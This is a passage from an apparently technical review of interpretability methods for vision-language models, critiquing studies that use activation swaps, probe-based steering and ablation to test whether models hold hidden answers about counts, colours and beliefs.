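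Even this comparison would not isolate the evidence from the image. In the earlier two-number example, a is the true answer, b is the language prior and the score for "yes" is 0.2a + b. If the receiver's state is (1, −0.5) and a same-answer donor's state is (1, 0.4), the swap raises the score from −0.3 to 0.6 and corrects the answer, but the whole change comes from b. A donor with the same question but a different picture would keep b roughly constant. If that picture lacks the object and the donor's state is (−1, −0.5), the score falls from −0.3 to −0.7. The answer is still "no", but the drop in the score shows that the model uses a. Opposite-answer donors can therefore be informative if they share the receiver's question and the researcher records the scores.

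Zhang swapped states at three positions: the first token, the last image position and the last position of the prompt. The first token comes before anything that differs between the inputs, so swapping its state changes nothing. If the image precedes the question, the last image position cannot contain the answer either, and it is only one of 576 image positions in LLaVA-1.5. By contrast, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows that VLM answers about an object's colour can flip when states are swapped at all positions together, and notes that visual information is distributed across hundreds of image tokens. Of Zhang's three positions, only the last position of the prompt is likely to hold an answer, and the pairing rule makes a correction unlikely there.

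### One attention head in InternVL3

Each attention step consists of several heads, which copy information between positions in parallel. Zhang also swapped the outputs of single heads and found one clear exception to the null result. In InternVL3, swapping the output of head 2 in layer 20 at the last position corrected 13 of 50 errors. The same swap corrected 16 of 50 in a second sample, so the effect is probably not a chance result of testing many heads.

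| Change to InternVL3, second sample | Errors corrected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Donor's output for head 2, layer 20 | 16 |
| Random vector of the same length in its place | 7 |
| Zeros in its place | 5 |
| Swap of head 3, layer 20, instead | 0 |
| Swap of head 2, layer 19, instead | 3 |

The head clearly affects the answer, but these flips are not evidence that it encodes the right one. The donor inputs had the opposite right answer, and even replacing the head's output with zeros corrected five errors. On a yes/no question, any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right. It is also uncertain whether the donor's output and a random vector differ in their effects (p = 0.056). Zhang found that the head attends almost entirely to its own position and that "yes" and "no" are never among the five words its output favours most. Zhang therefore describes the head as influencing the answer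 without encoding it, and suggests that it gathers information already present at the last position.

Zhang also takes this head as proof that the method finds influential heads where they exist. The head does show that a swap can produce flips, but under the pairing rule the method would still miss a head that simply passed on the donor's answer.

The follow-up compared the head with only one other head in the same layer, although the first search had covered many more. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, show that a single comparison can be unreliable. They redirected the attention of sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL 8B and measured how much the answer followed the redirected attention. Randomly chosen sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84, a wider range than that of sets selected for attending to relevant parts of the image. They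 recommend comparing any such result with results from many randomly chosen sets.

The counts for Qwen's single-head search are inconsistent. Zhang gives its size as 21 layers × 3 positions × 32 heads × 50 pairs = 12,600 swaps, but the product is 100,800. The range defined for Qwen also contains 12 layers, not 21. Zhang reports no flips in the main text, but mentions one combination in the appendix with a flip in 1 of 50 pairs. These discrepancies do not affect the pairing problem, but they make it unclear how many heads Zhang tested.

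### What a null result can show

A null result is informative only if the same kind of swap can change the output when the model does use the state. Huang and Chang's experiment includes this positive control. Swapping object tokens changed the count in the middle layers, so a failed procedure or a poor choice of images does not explain the lack of effect in later layers. In a VLM, researchers can swap the last position's state at each layer and see how early the effect begins. At the final layer, the output must match the donor's.

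Lietzow and colleagues show that such swaps can flip a VLM's answers. They used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour strawberries usually are. They kept only the pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, and swapped the state at the last position between the runs for the two questions. In all five models, including the Qwen2.5-VL 7B that Zhang tested, at least half of the answers flipped in both directions at some layer. The state at this position can therefore decide the answer. But the two runs had different questions, so the swapped state may have carried which question to answer rather than the colour itself.

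As with ablation, the model may still use a copy of the information at another position. Replacing the states at more positions together reduces this risk but makes the result less specific. A null result for a single state therefore supports a claim only about that layer and position, on inputs like the ones tested.

The number of pairs also limits the claim. With no flips in 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true flip rate extends up to 7.1%. For Zhang's Qwen and InternVL3 results, it extends up to 8.0% and 10.6%. None of the three experiments therefore rules out a flip rate above 5%, which Zhang set as the threshold for an effect. An experiment with zero flips would need at least 72 pairs to do so.

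## Steering along the probe's direction

When researchers swap hidden states between two runs, an effect can come from anything that differs between the runs. Steering is more specific because it changes a state only along one chosen direction. If that direction comes from a probe, researchers can test whether pushing a state towards the probe's "yes" side also makes the model answer "yes". But if they use the right answer to decide which way to push, a corrected error may reflect their knowledge of the answer rather than information the model already had.

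### From probe weights to an added vector

Steering replaces a hidden state h with

h + αd

where d is a vector of length 1 and α is the strength. For a yes/no probe, d is the probe's direction w divided by its length. For a probe with one row of weights per label, researchers take the row for the label they want to reach and subtract the row for the label they want to leave. The push always raises the probe's own score for the target, so only a change in the model's output is evidence about the model.

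*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats the model's readout of a steered state as approximately linear, so adding d changes the output scores by roughly what the output head returns for d alone. A direction can separate two groups of states well and still have little effect, because the output head may return nearly the same score for both answers when applied to that direction.

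In the earlier two-number example, tripling a corrected the answer, which is the same as steering by 2 along the first axis. As with ablation, the result can mislead if the probe has learned the mixed direction (0.8, 0.6). Steering by one unit along that direction raises the language prior b from −0.5 to 0.1, so even a model that ignores a switches to "yes".

The best probe direction can also be a poor steering direction because it may include components that only help the probe cancel noise. Suppose one component of the state is x = a + n and another is y = n, where a represents the answer and n is noise. The best probe computes x − y, which equals a, so its direction is (1, −1). The average "yes" and "no" states differ only in x, but steering along (1, −1) also lowers y, which later layers may use for something else.

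Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this kind of mismatch in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, tested only on text. They constructed a series of directions, from one that corrects for noise, like x − y in the example, to the plain difference between the two average states. They used each direction to detect and to change truthfulness and sentiment. The best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing in all three models and for both concepts, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They calculated their probes with a formula, so trained probes may behave somewhat differently.

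The best layer for steering can also differ from the best layer for probing. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers in speech models. In one test on the speech recogniser Whisper, a layer's probe accuracy for the speaker's sex had a correlation of only 0.004 with the benefit of steering there. The probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers were adjacent. Steering that fails at the probe's best layer may therefore still work at another layer.

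### Strength, random directions and side effects

Hidden states vary in norm between models and layers, so the same α can barely change the state in one model or layer and overwhelm it in another. Researchers therefore usually scale the added vector by the state's norm or by how much states typically vary along the direction.

Steering that is too weak will not change an answer the model strongly favours. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards "unknown" on factual questions that the models had got wrong in all six attempts. When the wrong answer varied between attempts, steering raised the refusal rate by 18 to 44 percentage points. When the model repeated the same wrong answer, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points.

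Adding too large a steering vector changes the output whatever the vector's direction, because later layers receive a state unlike those they normally process. Steering with random vectors of the same length gives only a rough estimate of this general damage, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model relies on and so may disturb the model less than the probe's direction does.

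Sadeghi and Becker instead compared directions at strengths that had equal side effects. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far steering shifted the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, then set each direction's strength to produce the same small shift. They point out that equal side effects on neutral text don't guarantee equal side effects on the task itself.

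*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) describes another side effect, in which adding a probe's direction moves probability to words outside the intended set. Steering a model from "four" to "five" might also raise the probability of a word that is not a number. Researchers should report how often the steered model still gives a valid answer.

### Probing for the true count

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* tests for hidden answers in four VLMs: InternVL2 1B and 4B, and Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B. The paper introduces four synthetic datasets of 1,170 pictures each, showing one to nine objects on a white background. The datasets differ in whether the objects in a picture share a colour and whether they share a shape. The paper also uses a fifth dataset, the real-world images from CountBench that show at most nine objects.

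At each layer, the group trained separate probes on the last position to predict the true count, the count the model stated, and whether the model was wrong. For the two counts, they compared a probe that predicted a single number, which they rounded, a probe with a separate row of weights for each count, a probe that decoded the count as an angle on a circle, and a small neural network. On the generated pictures, all but the single-number probe had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 80%. The true count became decodable in earlier layers than the stated count, which was usually easiest to decode near the last layer.

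These scores cover all pictures, not just those the model got wrong, and the group chose each probe's layer by its score on held-out data. The objects in the generated pictures had a fixed size and did not overlap, so the coloured area grows with the count. A probe could estimate the count from this area even if the model had not counted anything. The group suspects that its error probes on the vision encoder use a similar shortcut by recognising crowded pictures, where the models make more mistakes.

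The group used a method called SVCCA to test whether the true and stated counts lie along the same directions. SVCCA extracts the main directions from the weights of each count's probe and measures how closely the two sets can be aligned, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The overlap was low for the circular probe and the neural network, and higher but still limited for the linear probes. The group concludes that the models encode the true count in directions only weakly connected to their answers, which would make the encoding misaligned.

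A low overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline, however. With 936 training pictures per generated dataset and 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-VL 8B, many different directions fit the labels equally well. Two probes for the true count, trained on different halves of the pictures, might also overlap little, but the group reports no such comparison. On one dataset, Qwen3-VL 8B stated the true count for 92.3% of the pictures, so the probes for the true and stated counts had nearly the same labels. If their overlap was low on that dataset, most of the difference probably came from the fitting.

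### Steering with the right answer supplied

The group tested steering on InternVL2 1B with the four generated datasets. At the layer where the linear probe for the true count did best, they pushed the last position's state along

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

where y is the true count, ŷ is the count the model had stated, and w_y and w_ŷ are the probe's weights for those counts. They multiplied this direction by α and by the root mean square of the state's components, with α between 5 and 65. The model's states have 896 dimensions, so the added vector was between about 17% and 220% as long as the state itself.

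On pictures with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to a peak of about 46% at a moderate steering strength. On the two datasets where all objects in a picture had the same shape, it rose by 6 to 8 points. Stronger steering eventually reduced accuracy, which fell below its starting level at an α of about 45 on pictures with one colour and varied shapes. Steering along random directions either reduced accuracy or, at low strengths, left it near its starting level.

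The group concludes that the probe's direction plays a causal role in the model's answer. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but the formula contains y, the correct count, so the researchers pushed the model towards a count they had looked up for each picture.

Suppose someone gives the model a blank picture, picks a random number from one to nine, and steers towards it. If the model names that number, its answer is scored as correct, although neither the picture nor the hidden state had contained the answer. Higher accuracy under this kind of steering therefore measures control over the stated number. It does not show that the model had the right count or that it normally uses this direction to choose its answer.

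A random direction does not address this problem, because it contains no information about the right answer. The comparison may also be unequal on pictures the model had already counted correctly. For those pictures, y and ŷ are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero. Accuracy fell below its starting level at high strengths, which could not have happened if the group had left those pictures unsteered, so the formula doesn't fully describe what they did. Steering in a random direction on these pictures can lower accuracy but not raise it, because the answers are already correct.

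Steering towards a chosen wrong count would be a better control, but the group reports no such test. A researcher could take pictures for which the model says "four", half of them with five objects and half with three. They would steer the model on each picture once towards "five" and once towards "three", at the same strength, and record how often it names the target. The table shows two possible results with made-up figures.

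| | Five objects, target "five" | Five objects, target "three" | Three objects, target "five" | Three objects, target "three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The push alone determines the change | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Evidence about the true count helps | 75% | 45% | 45% | 75% |

In the second row, the true count is easier to reach than an equally distant wrong count, so the model must have some information that favours the true one. That information may lie outside the steered state, since later layers can still use the image positions. Using both kinds of picture also keeps a general preference for "five" or "three" from affecting the comparison.

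Researchers can also let the probe choose the target, by steering from the count the model stated to the count the probe predicts from the same state. Because researchers no longer supply the correct answer, this steering can raise accuracy on new pictures only if the state contains information about the right count. Higher accuracy still would not show that the model uses the direction when nobody steers it.

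### Asking the model again

The group also used its error probes to decide when to ask a model to reconsider. If the probe predicted an error, they repeated the model's answer in a second prompt, said the answer was definitely wrong and asked for the correct count. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average.

The largest gain was for InternVL2 4B on pictures with varied colours and shapes, where accuracy rose 15.6 points, from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again about the same number of randomly chosen pictures gave 45.7%, and asking again about every picture gave 50.9%, so most of the gain came from asking again and not from the probe's choice of pictures. The probe was more useful for InternVL2 1B on the same pictures. Asking again every time lowered accuracy from 26.5% to 23.5%, while asking again only when the probe predicted an error raised it to 31.8%.

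These gains are weak evidence of a hidden count because the second prompt also rules out an answer. Choosing at random among the other eight counts would correct 12.5% of the errors. When the probes correctly flagged an error by InternVL2 1B, the second prompt corrected only 8% to 11% of them on three of the generated datasets, and about 16% on the fourth. For InternVL2 4B's largest gain, it corrected 26% to 28%. That is better than random choice, but a model could also achieve it by guessing a nearby number.

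### Beliefs that do not change actions

*CARD* (Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling, 2026) avoids the supplied-answer problem by steering one kind of information and measuring the answer to a different question. In its grid world, two agents hold levers that open gates for a traveller. A VLM sees four to eight frames and answers questions about one of the agents. For a lever operator, the belief question is whether the agent saw the traveller cross, and the action question is whether it should release the lever. If the model uses the agent's belief to choose an action, steering that belief should change the action it recommends.

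The belief probes were 78% to 94% accurate across four VLMs in the main results, and 92% to 100% accurate in a separate check on three of them. The probes classified whether a statement about the agent's belief matched the scene or negated a matching statement. In one control, Majumdar and colleagues used the same view of the scene for both statements, so the probe had to rely on the difference between the two texts. Accuracy changed by at most two points, so the probes may have learned partly from the wording rather than from what the agent could see.

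The steering experiment used the 56 attention heads with the most accurate probes. Each head's output at the last position was shifted by ten standard deviations, either forward or backward along its probe's direction. The table shows how often the two opposite shifts led to different answers about the first lever operator.

| Model | Belief direction, belief question | Belief direction, action question | Action direction, action question |
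|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 15.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.3% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 31.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models encode the belief and use it to answer the belief question, but not to choose an action. The last column weakens this conclusion. Even steering along the action probes' direction did not change the recommended action, so the belief direction may have failed because this method cannot change that answer. Only the direction for what the agent knows had a larger effect, changing 15.3% of InternVL2.5's action answers.

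The unsteered answers support the same conclusion. For this operator, all four models recommended "don't release" in every scenario. Majumdar and colleagues describe the answers before steering as mixed, but that is true only if other agents are included. With such a strong default, the belief could affect the scores for "release" and "don't release" without changing the answer. They recorded the answers but not the scores, so their results cannot show whether the belief had no effect on the scores or too small an effect to change the answer.

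Removing the belief direction also left the action answers almost unchanged. This test also has a floor effect, because the answer was already constant. In addition, the formula multiplies the removed component by its standard deviation, so the setting described as full removal is complete only if that deviation is 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, was right in 30.6% of the scenarios where the operator could see the gate, at every steering strength. Always answering "don't release" would get the same score, because that answer is correct in 44 of those 144 scenarios.

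### What a positive control has to show

As with swaps, a failed steering attempt is informative only if a comparable attempt succeeds. Majumdar and colleagues report two positive controls. Steering along the belief direction changed answers to the belief question, and the same procedure changed answers about CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. These results rule out a programming error that prevents steering from having any effect.

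In the CLEVR control, steering Gemma 4 along the direction for shape raised its accuracy on counting from 20% to 80%, while steering along the direction for counting raised it only to 46%. Both gains come from whichever of two opposite pushes worked better. The control shows that strong pushes can change answers, but not that the directions carry the content that their probes detect.

For the action question, a positive control would have to change the action. Researchers could add a sentence saying that the traveller has crossed and check that the model then recommends releasing the lever. They could use the difference between the average states with and without this sentence as a steering direction. Suppose this direction made the model recommend "release" in the original scenarios, while the belief direction still had no effect on the scores at a similar level of disturbance. Weak steering,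 or an answer that steering can't change, could then no longer explain the failure. The result would show that the model doesn't use the belief as the probe reads it, at those heads and that position. It might still use the belief in a nonlinear form or from another position.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether multimodal models use visual representations when they reason about space in text. Their experiment is a closer positive control for an informative probe direction with no selective effect. In each model, they calculated the direction between the average text state and the average image state, then removed it while the model answered text-only questions. If the direction mattered specifically for spatial reasoning, removing it should reduce accuracy more on spatial tasks, such as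 following instructions to move around a grid, than on logic tasks.

BAGEL, one of the models, has separate pathways for understanding images and generating them. A probe on the understanding pathway's direction distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 72.9% accuracy at the last layer, but removing this direction from layers 21 to 27 did not harm spatial tasks more than logic tasks. Removing the generation pathway's direction at the same layers and strength lowered spatial accuracy by 16.8 points more than logic accuracy, so the method could produce a selective effect in these layers. Removing 16 directions from the understanding pathway lowered accuracy more on logic tasks (32.3 points) than on spatial ones (19.7 points).

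In Qwen3-VL 8B, the pattern was reversed, and a direction that was a poor probe for the type of task still had a large effect on accuracy. At layer 8, a probe on the text–image direction distinguished the two kinds of prompt with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. Removing the direction there lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 2.0.

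Adding to the same direction at layer 8 changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Steering alone would have suggested that the model does not use the direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses it to full capacity, so adding more does not help. The additions may also have been too small. They added up to 10 times a unit vector, while the average text state and the average image state in these layers are at least 786 units apart. Unless they rescaled the strength, the largest addition was at most about 1.3% of that distance. But increasing each state's existing component along the direction by up to half also had no effect, which fits their explanation better.

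## From a used answer to grounded reasoning

Steering and swaps can show that a VLM uses an answer in its hidden states. But the model may have gotten that answer from the wording of the question, or from the image without the reasoning a researcher expects. Calling the reasoning grounded therefore requires evidence about where the answer came from and which steps led to it.

### Four claims about one answer

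In one of their tasks, Dai and colleagues showed VLMs a set of cards, each with a one-way connection between two points and its cost, and asked for the cheapest path from A to H. When a model gives the right path, a researcher might claim that:

1. The path is decodable from a hidden state.
2. The model uses the path encoded there.
3. The path comes from the connections and costs in the picture.
4. The model found the path by adding up costs and comparing the totals.

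A probe can decode a path that the model doesn't use. For example, it might read the path from the last layer's outputs at the image positions, which no later computation uses.

A model can also use a path that doesn't come from the picture. Suppose the question mentions that a colleague recommends A–C–F–H, and the model repeats that path. Inserting a state from a run with a different recommendation changes the answer, so the model uses the path in that state, but changing the costs in the picture has no effect. The small Qwen model's correct leg counts in normal pictures may be a real example, since its answers rarely reflected the change when Zhou and colleagues altered the number of legs.

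On these cards, a model could get the answer from the picture without the supposed steps. Each connection on the cheapest path cost between 1 and 4, and every other connection cost at least 5 more than the whole path. The three cheapest connections therefore always formed the right path, and a model could pick them out without adding up any costs. Its answer would still be grounded, because it would follow any change in the costs. The connections on the path were also always numbered 1 to 3. Dai and colleagues acknowledge both cues, and report that models also failed to combine facts in a stricter version with randomly numbered connections and overlapping costs.

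Researchers have to intervene on the supposed steps to test for them. If a model compares totals, raising the total that a hidden state encodes for one path should make the model less likely to choose that path. A written explanation can't replace this test. *Cosine Misleads* notes that earlier work found a language model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful to its actual computation.

### Harding's conditions for representation

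Philosophers have asked when decodable information counts as something the model represents. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. The hidden states must carry information about a property, the model must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for a state to misrepresent the property.

Her opening example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, the researcher has to know what it means for the model to represent a word's part of speech, and to represent it incorrectly.

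Harding tests for information with a probe, which must keep its loss on held-out examples below some threshold. Her test for use is an ablation. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so she considers every plausible way of decoding it, such as all accurate linear probes of minimal size. If g is a probe, h the original state and a(h) the altered one, the ablation has to satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

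for every successful probe g in this set, where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. In other words, all the probes must become less certain. The ablation must also leave other information in the state unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse by the standard of its task, the model was using the information.

The misrepresentation criterion exists because a representation should help explain failures as well as successes. For Harding, a state misrepresents a property if it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a label it lacks.

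This separates two kinds of error on the ostrich with three legs. The state may stand for "two" and the later layers follow it, which would be misrepresentation, or it may stand for "three" and the later layers fail to follow it, which would be hidden knowledge. A probe that reads "three" on this trial supports the hidden-knowledge explanation only if the state normally guides the model's count. One sign of this would be that when the probe reads a wrong count in other pictures, the model tends to give the same wrong count.

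Mutual information cannot distinguish these cases, because it describes a correlation, and a correlation isn't right or wrong about a particular picture. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that any account based on mutual information has to explain what makes a state wrong by the model's own standards, without relying on an outside interpreter. A language model that predicts the next word well seems to do nothing wrong by its own standards. "Two" may be an excellent prediction for text about an ostrich's legs, even when the picture shows three. Harding avoids the problem by stipulating the task and measuring success against it.

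*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this solution makes representation depend on the chosen task, so claims about representation lose much of their generality and explanatory value. The paper also drops the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular task. But tying the claim to a task is useful for probe studies, because a VLM may use the colour of a node for one question and not for another.

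### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask for more, because they want to know when a language model has something like a belief. They look for an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree.

| Standard | Requirement | Possible test in a VLM |
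|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where one would expect the model to have true beliefs | Use simple questions about clearly visible objects |
| Coherence | The beliefs are consistent, also across rewordings and logical combinations | Compare "Is the cup left of the dog?" with "Is the dog right of the cup?" |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects | Train a probe on colours and test it on positions |
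| Use | The representation guides what the model does | Change it and measure the output scores |

Herrmann and Levinstein require that the model use the representation because beliefs guide action in both everyday psychology and decision theory. They require accuracy and coherence so that the beliefs can explain why language models succeed so often. Uniformity helps people studying the model predict its behaviour on new subjects.

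High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a test set. The probe may instead detect whether a claim is easy to verify online or whether most Westerners believe it. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that another group had trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" reduced accuracy to between 40% and 60%. Some training on other negated sentences did not fix the problem.

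Coherence alone is also too weak to identify a representation of what is true, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be almost as consistent.

The accuracy standard applies only to questions on which the model should have true beliefs. On other questions, a good measure of belief has to capture false beliefs too. This matters for error trials because a probe for correct answers is trained to predict them whether or not the model believes them. If such a probe is right on an error trial, the model may have held a true belief that it failed to express, or it may have held a false one while the probe decoded the right answer from other information in the state.

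VLM studies have mostly left coherence and uniformity untested. Kawasaki and colleagues, for example, trained separate probes for colours, spelling, page components and charts. A probe can show that a model represents a count or a colour without generalising across subjects, but a probe that works on a single task offers little support for the stronger claim that the model believes the right answer.

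### A looser sense of hidden knowledge

In the 2025 paper *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues use a definition of knowledge that requires neither use nor belief. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score every answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

K measures external knowledge when the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge when they come from its internal computations, for instance through a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and a proposed answer. The model has hidden knowledge when its internal knowledge exceeds its external knowledge. In three open language models answering factual questions without access to documents, the average relative gap was 40%. For some questions, the internal scores ranked the right answer above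 every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This definition suits someone who wants to get better answers out of a model. They can generate many candidates and let the probe choose, which is worthwhile if it picks more right answers, whether or not the model would have used the same information. The definition also lets researchers measure knowledge question by question, without having to alter one property of a state and nothing else, which is difficult. Harding, as well as Herrmann and Levinstein, require that the model use the information because they want to explain what the model does. Information that only a probe reads doesn't help explain this, since the model would have behaved the same way without it.

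The looser sense is also easier to defend for factual recall than for questions about a picture. The question "Who wrote this novel?" does not contain the answer, so if a probe can recognise the right author for novels absent from its training data, the information probably comes from what the language model learned. But a picture of a three-legged ostrich shows how many legs the ostrich has, so a probe might find "hidden knowledge" of the number even in a network that has never learned to count.

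### Visual vectors that the model can do without

Some VLMs use latent visual reasoning, in which the model generates a series of vectors before it answers and feeds each one back as its next input, as it would a word. Training pulls these vectors towards the vision encoder's vectors for the part of the image that matters to the question. The generated vectors are meant to serve as an intermediate step in which the model reasons by picturing that region. *Cosine Misleads* tests whether the answer depends on the generated vectors.

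The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 438,000 questions with marked image regions. The baseline's training loss was

prediction loss + 0.1 × squared distance between the visual vectors and their targets

One variant added noise to the visual inputs during training. Another dropped the distance term for the last 1,000 of 2,500 training steps. Two more split the visual vectors into two or three stages, starting with an enlarged region and ending with the relevant one. The test was V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about details in cluttered scenes. Linear probes predicted the correct option's letter from the state that produces the answer and from the last visual vector fed back into the model.

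| Variant | Cosine with target | Model's accuracy | Probe on answer state | Probe on visual vector | Change with vectors set to zero | Change with vectors from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Added noise | 0.556 | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Distance term dropped | 0.464 | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
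| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

The probe's 69.1% accuracy on the baseline's answer state, compared with 25% for guessing among four letters, is to be expected. The output head reads this same state, so a linear probe with the head's weights would come close to the model's own accuracy of 70.2%. The probe's accuracy therefore reflects how well the model does on the test, and *Cosine Misleads* likewise describes a high value here as a feature of any working model. In all five variants, the probe did slightly worse than the model, so the results show no sign of right answers that the model failed to give.

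The probe on the visual vector scored 32.5%, below the 37% from always choosing A (71 of 191 questions). But a visual vector can help the model answer without encoding the letter of the correct option. Training pushes the vector to resemble a region of the image, such as a yellow car, and later layers could use it to identify the car's colour and match "yellow" to option B. A probe for the colour would have better tested what the vector contributes. Each probe was also trained on only about 150 questions, for a vector with 2,048 dimensions, so it could easily have missed weaker information.

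The corruption test is better evidence. At every step where the model generated a visual vector, the study set the vector to zero, added noise at one of three levels, or replaced it with a vector from another question. Accuracy changed by at most 4.2 points, and the largest change was an improvement. With the vectors set to zero, the baseline still scored about 10 to 12 points higher than the staged variants, so the contents of the vectors cannot explain most of that gap. *Cosine Misleads* concludes that the models largely bypass their visual vectors, and that the extra training loss affects accuracy by changing the weights of the language model as a whole.

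Another result also suggests that the answer did not depend on the visual vectors. In the pass before the model generated any of them, a probe on the average of the question positions found the right letter in 54.4% of cases for the baseline and 62.2% for the variant without the late distance term. The study uses this probe to control for the wording of the question. But if the image came before the question, these positions could also contain image information, and the model may already have worked out much of the answer there.

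The test has gaps. On 191 questions, a change of 2.6 points is a net difference of five answers, and the net change can be small even when many answers flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The study measured accuracy but not the output scores, and it has no positive control, meaning a model known to depend on its visual vectors. Finally, the corruption affects only the input vectors. Their positions stay in the sequence and can still collect information from the picture through attention, so the positions may be useful even if the vectors are not.

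The main result, a correlation of −0.94 between accuracy and the vectors' cosine similarity to their targets, comes from only five models, each trained once. The models form two clusters. The two staged variants have high similarity and 57% accuracy, and the other three have lower similarity and about 70% accuracy. Any measure that separates the clusters will correlate strongly with accuracy, whatever the cause. Among the three variants without stages, the one with the lowest similarity was also the least accurate, contrary to the overall pattern. Leaving out one variant at a time, as the study does for its probe results, cannot reveal this problem because both clusters remain. The correlations between the probes and the corruption effects have the same weakness.

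### Every fact and still the wrong set

A model may depend on all the relevant facts in a picture and still fail to combine them. Dai and colleagues designed their main task to separate these abilities. Each card lists an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and the other items it is compatible with. The model has to choose the only set of three items (two if there are only two cards) that stays within limits on cost and weight, includes a certain colour, does not have too many items of one type, and contains only items that are compatible with each other.

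Reading the cards is not enough to find the answer. Suppose items A, B, C and D cost 5, 6, 9 and 4, the limit for three items is 18, and B and D are incompatible. C fits the budget with A and D, but not with A and B. A, B and D cost only 15, but are ruled out because they include both B and D. The answer is A, C and D. No single card contains this answer, and whether C belongs in it depends on the other items. With eight cards, there are 56 possible sets of three.

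The models read the cards almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-VL 3B reported every field correctly on all 8,000 cards when it saw them one at a time. When shown grids of eight cards and asked about each card in turn, it got every field right on 362 of 400 grids. Yet it chose the right set on 5.8% of those 362 grids, compared with 1.8% for guessing. Gemma 3 27B, the best of the eight models on this task, chose the right set on 19.75% of all 400 grids, and on 33.5% when it received the facts as text.

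The models could also find the right cards when told what to look for. Qwen2.5-VL 7B picked out the three items in 97.5% of cases when the question described each one, but in only 12.25% when the model had to work out which items satisfied the constraints. Dai and colleagues then tested the constraints in groups. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL 7B's results on pictures with eight cards. The guessing rates are calculated from the average number of acceptable sets.

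| Constraints | Acceptable sets out of 56 | Guessing | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.31 | 65% | 95.25% |
| Cost and weight | 14.87 | 27% | 49.5% |
| Compatibility | 3.36 | 6% | 29.75% |
| All | 1 | 1.8% | 13.25% |

The model did better than guessing in every row, so it made some use of the facts. Dai and colleagues point out that the fall from 95% to 13% is partly due to the smaller number of acceptable answers. The results also don't show that all the facts were available when the model chose a set. The questions about single cards and the requests for a valid set were separate runs, and a model that can report a cost when asked may not retrieve it when the question mentions only a budget.

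The probes tested what information was available at the last position of the prompt, as the model chose its answer. A membership probe predicted whether a given item was in the right set, and a correctness probe predicted whether the model's answer would be right. With eight cards in a picture, the AUC was around 0.7 for membership but only 0.52 to 0.61 for correctness. Parts of the solution were therefore easier to predict from the model's states than whether its answer would be right.

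An average AUC of 0.7 for single items is still far from a solution. If eight membership predictions were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right in only 10% of cases. The AUC also varied widely between items. For Qwen2.5-VL 3B, it was about 0.85 for item A and only about 0.62 for items E and F.

With four cards, membership was much easier to decode. The probe's AUC for Qwen2.5-VL 3B was at least 0.96 for every item, although the model chose the right set only 53% of the time. However, only one item has to be left out, and compatibility alone usually determines which. A probe might recognise that item by its short compatibility list, without combining costs, weights and colours, so the high AUC may not reflect a hidden answer. Results for the error trials alone, compared with a baseline that uses only the compatibility lists, would show how much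 of the solution the states contain when the model fails.

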